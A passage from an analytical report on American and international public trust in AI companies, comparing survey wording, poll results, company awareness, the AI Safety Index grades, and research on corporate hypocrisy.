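| Intentions | The companies' proposals for regulation are "primarily designed to protect the public" | 9% chose this, 43% said the proposals mainly benefit the companies, 15% said both equally and 33% weren't sure |
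| Right to decide | In safety disputes "AI companies should generally have the final say" | 15% chose this, 49% chose the government and 35% weren't sure |

A journalist could therefore use the same people's answers to report that 45% of Americans trust AI or that 9% do. Part of the gap arises because only the question about accuracy had no "not sure" option. Among people who gave a definite answer to the other two questions, 13% thought the proposals mainly protect the public and 23% would give companies the final say. Those shares are still low, especially since the option favouring the companies included a reason (that they understand the technology better than regulators) and the option favouring the government did not.

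Offering a middle option has a similar effect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a recent Pew survey, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were more excited than concerned. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

Loaded wording may matter less than one would expect. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that in July 2026, 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts agreed that AI chief executives are "part of a corrupt elite", wording that seems to be the pollster's own. When Navigator simply asked for their opinion of AI companies, 65% were unfavourable and 23% favourable. People like the technology better than its makers. Navigator Research's *Americans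 Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI itself favourably in October and 45% unfavourably, though this was a national sample.

### The main American surveys

Anthropic paid YouGov to carry out the largest survey and published the results in June (Anthropic, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked about companies and AI twice, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest findings. Bentley University and Gallup ask a related question every year, with the most recent results in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

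| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 November to 11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Do they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | 15% did |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17 to 23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | How much confidence do they have in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly"? | 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some and 59% had little or none |
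| Gallup | 2026, American adults | How much do they trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% trusted them a lot or some |

Anthropic's question comes closest to measuring authority because it is about who should make decisions. AI companies scored lowest of all the institutions in the survey. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one trusted institution, and most did not include AI companies.

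Anthropic, the sponsor, had little reason to want such a poor result for its industry. But the result did suit its policy campaign, since the company was that same month calling for mandatory testing by independent evaluators. The huge sample reduces the margin of error to 0.6 percentage points, which rules out chance in the selection of respondents as an explanation but doesn't correct for a badly worded question.

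Pew found that 59% of respondents lacked confidence in companies in both 2024 and 2026, but the parties moved in opposite directions. The share lacking confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups were judging the same companies, so the change probably has more to do with who was in the White House than with what the companies did. Gallup found that trust among Republicans fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, but it asked about businesses in general, which would include a supermarket that uses AI to set prices.

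Americans have even less confidence in the government than in AI companies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 25% had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 33% had the same confidence in companies to behave responsibly. Yet Verasight's respondents preferred the government to have the final say by more than three to one. People seem to think the government has the right to decide even when they expect it to decide badly, and companies can't gain that kind of legitimacy just by being more competent.

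The public also supports much of what Anthropic has asked for. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Few of the same respondents thought the companies' proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, so most were agreeing with the policies rather than deferring to the companies.

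A mission to benefit humanity hasn't given AI companies an unusually good reputation either. In a Verasight poll, 27% said AI companies do more good than harm and 37% said they do more harm than good, compared with 25% and 40% for oil and gas companies. Banks were rated better than both, and social media companies much worse. In September, the month when Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace, nearly three in four Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

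### Telling the companies apart

A company can't earn moral authority from people who have never heard of it. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they knew. About 96% had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Fewer than half knew Anthropic even though its dispute with the Pentagon had been in the headlines for weeks. Only 1.8% claimed to know a company the researchers had made up, which means that few respondents were ticking boxes at random.

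Amodei is no better known. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found in an April survey of 2,000 adults that 12% viewed him favourably, 13% viewed him unfavourably, and the rest had no opinion or didn't know him.

People who know Anthropic may think fairly well of it. In the 2026 Axios Harris reputation ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was one point. A company that both parties respect equally is closer to having moral authority than one that appeals mainly to the president's supporters.

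These scores call for caution because The Harris Poll (2026) had people rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and each company got about 325 ratings. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees 26 points more likely than those who had stopped at high school. Anthropic's score therefore comes from an unusual part of the public, while OpenAI's comes from something closer to the whole. Dividing 325 people by party also leaves groups so small that a measured gap of one point could easily be several points in reality.

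Other polls don't show the same lead. On YouGov's measure of how much people like a brand they have heard of, ChatGPT scored 22.4, Claude 15.2 and the average AI brand 10.4. These are ratings of products, and people may enjoy using ChatGPT without admiring OpenAI.

In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Gizmodo reported that about 75% distrusted Amodei and about as many distrusted Altman. TechSpot put trust in Altman at 31%, second to Satya Nadella's 35%, which would make Altman slightly more trusted than Amodei. Some of the distrust of Amodei may come from people who had never heard of him. Even so, young Americans don't seem to give him credit for his warnings.

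Telling people about Anthropic's conduct may change this. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), respondents across party lines praised Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms after the question explained what the company had done.

### Outside the United States

American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. About half of respondents worldwide trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

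None of this measures trust in frontier developers. A bank in Jakarta that uses AI to detect fraud counts as a company that uses AI, and a customer who trusts it with her data may have no view about OpenAI. People in countries with high trust in government may also be more willing to trust institutions of any kind. There is no good international evidence on whether people accept that an American company has any right to decide how AI develops.

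### What AI researchers think

AI researchers know the companies much better than the public does but trust them only slightly more. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2021. The researchers had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or armed forces. The survey is mainly useful as history, because it was conducted before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT was released.

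In 2024, Pew asked 1,013 American AI experts who had written or presented work at AI conferences how much confidence they had in companies to handle AI responsibly. About 55% had little or none, compared with 59% of the public that year. The figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies. Insiders may trust companies more because they have seen how carefully their colleagues work, or because people who distrust companies tend not to join them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

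Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for a study published in 2025 and found them far more positive about AI than the public was. This optimism doesn't imply trust in AI developers, since a researcher can expect AI to cure diseases and still object to how OpenAI is run.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety. It collects public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The 2026 edition covers nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

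No company did well in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, on a scale where a B is normally worth 3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta, which has never claimed much of a safety mission, therefore finished above xAI, whose founder has warned about extinction for over a decade.

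Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause dangerous development. In the previous edition, companies got only Ds and Fs for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the gap between the companies' ambitions and their plans "kind of jarring".

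The index has obvious weaknesses. Only five of the eight companies in the 2025 edition answered the questionnaire, and a company that answers gives the panel more to reward. As eWeek points out, the grades don't certify how safely a model performs. The institute also campaigns, and would presumably welcome bad marks for the industry. But it doesn't seem to favour its donors, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and his company still received a failing grade.

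The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable evidence about moral authority than the grades. The experts distinguish between developers and put Anthropic first, but a C+ is a poor basis for asking others to defer.

### Hypocrisy and broken promises

Companies that warn about AI and build it anyway face constant accusations of hypocrisy. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, uses a series of experiments to study what people object to in hypocrites. It argues that people feel deceived, because someone who condemns a bad act implies that he doesn't do it himself, and that this explains their objection better than weakness of will or inconsistency does.

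"Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?" found that condemning bad behaviour made a person seem good, even more convincingly than saying "I don't do this". People judged hypocrites more harshly than those who had lied directly about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act while admitting that they sometimes did it too. Confessing to an unrelated fault didn't help.

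On this theory, the companies' reputations should depend on what their warnings imply about the companies themselves. Some people felt misled when Anthropic moved to the frontier, but Amodei now openly admits that leading the field speeds it up, which is closer to honest hypocrisy. OpenAI's failure to keep its computing pledge looks worse because the public learned of it from journalists. But Jordan and colleagues studied individuals and fairly ordinary wrongs, and people may be less forgiving of honest hypocrisy when the admitted wrong could kill them.

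*Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), by Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz, reports experiments in which people were told about a company's statement on social responsibility and some behaviour that contradicted it. People saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the behaviour, though vaguer wording then reduced the damage. A company that might break a promise can therefore protect its reputation by wording it vaguely, even though a specific promise, such as OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, is much more useful to outsiders.

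There seems to be no comparable experiment on frontier developers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction warnings didn't test whether the warnings made people trust the companies. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 55% of 1,000 American adults said in August 2026 that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. They were predicting their reactions to a hypothetical slowdown, and people often make such predictions poorly.

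### One week in February

No survey shows how any one reversal changed trust in a company. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause dangerous training on 24 February 2026 and refused the Pentagon's demands two days later. Pew finished its interviews on 23 February and didn't ask about individual companies. The Harris interviews ran from 13 February to 3 March, so the results combine answers given before and after the two events. Anthropic was also new to the Harris ranking that year, as The Washington Times (2026) noted, so there is no earlier score to compare. Even with a perfectly timed poll, it would have been hard to separate the effects of two events so close together.

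A panel that interviews the same people repeatedly can measure changes in opinion better. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. In its *Topline Report* (2026), opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. The method can evidently detect a real shift within four months, but the centre didn't ask about trust in AI companies.

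Pollsters could also measure deference directly by varying whom they name as the source of a proposal. Verasight did this in its June survey, which described a plan to make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. It told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the plan and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a difference that might be due to chance.

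The same design would work for a safety rule that Anthropic has proposed. If support rose when people saw Anthropic's name, some of them would be deferring to the company rather than just judging the rule. They might be deferring only to its expertise, so researchers could also tell a third group that the rule would cost Anthropic a lot of money. That information wouldn't make the company seem more expert, so a further rise in support would probably come from trust in its motives.
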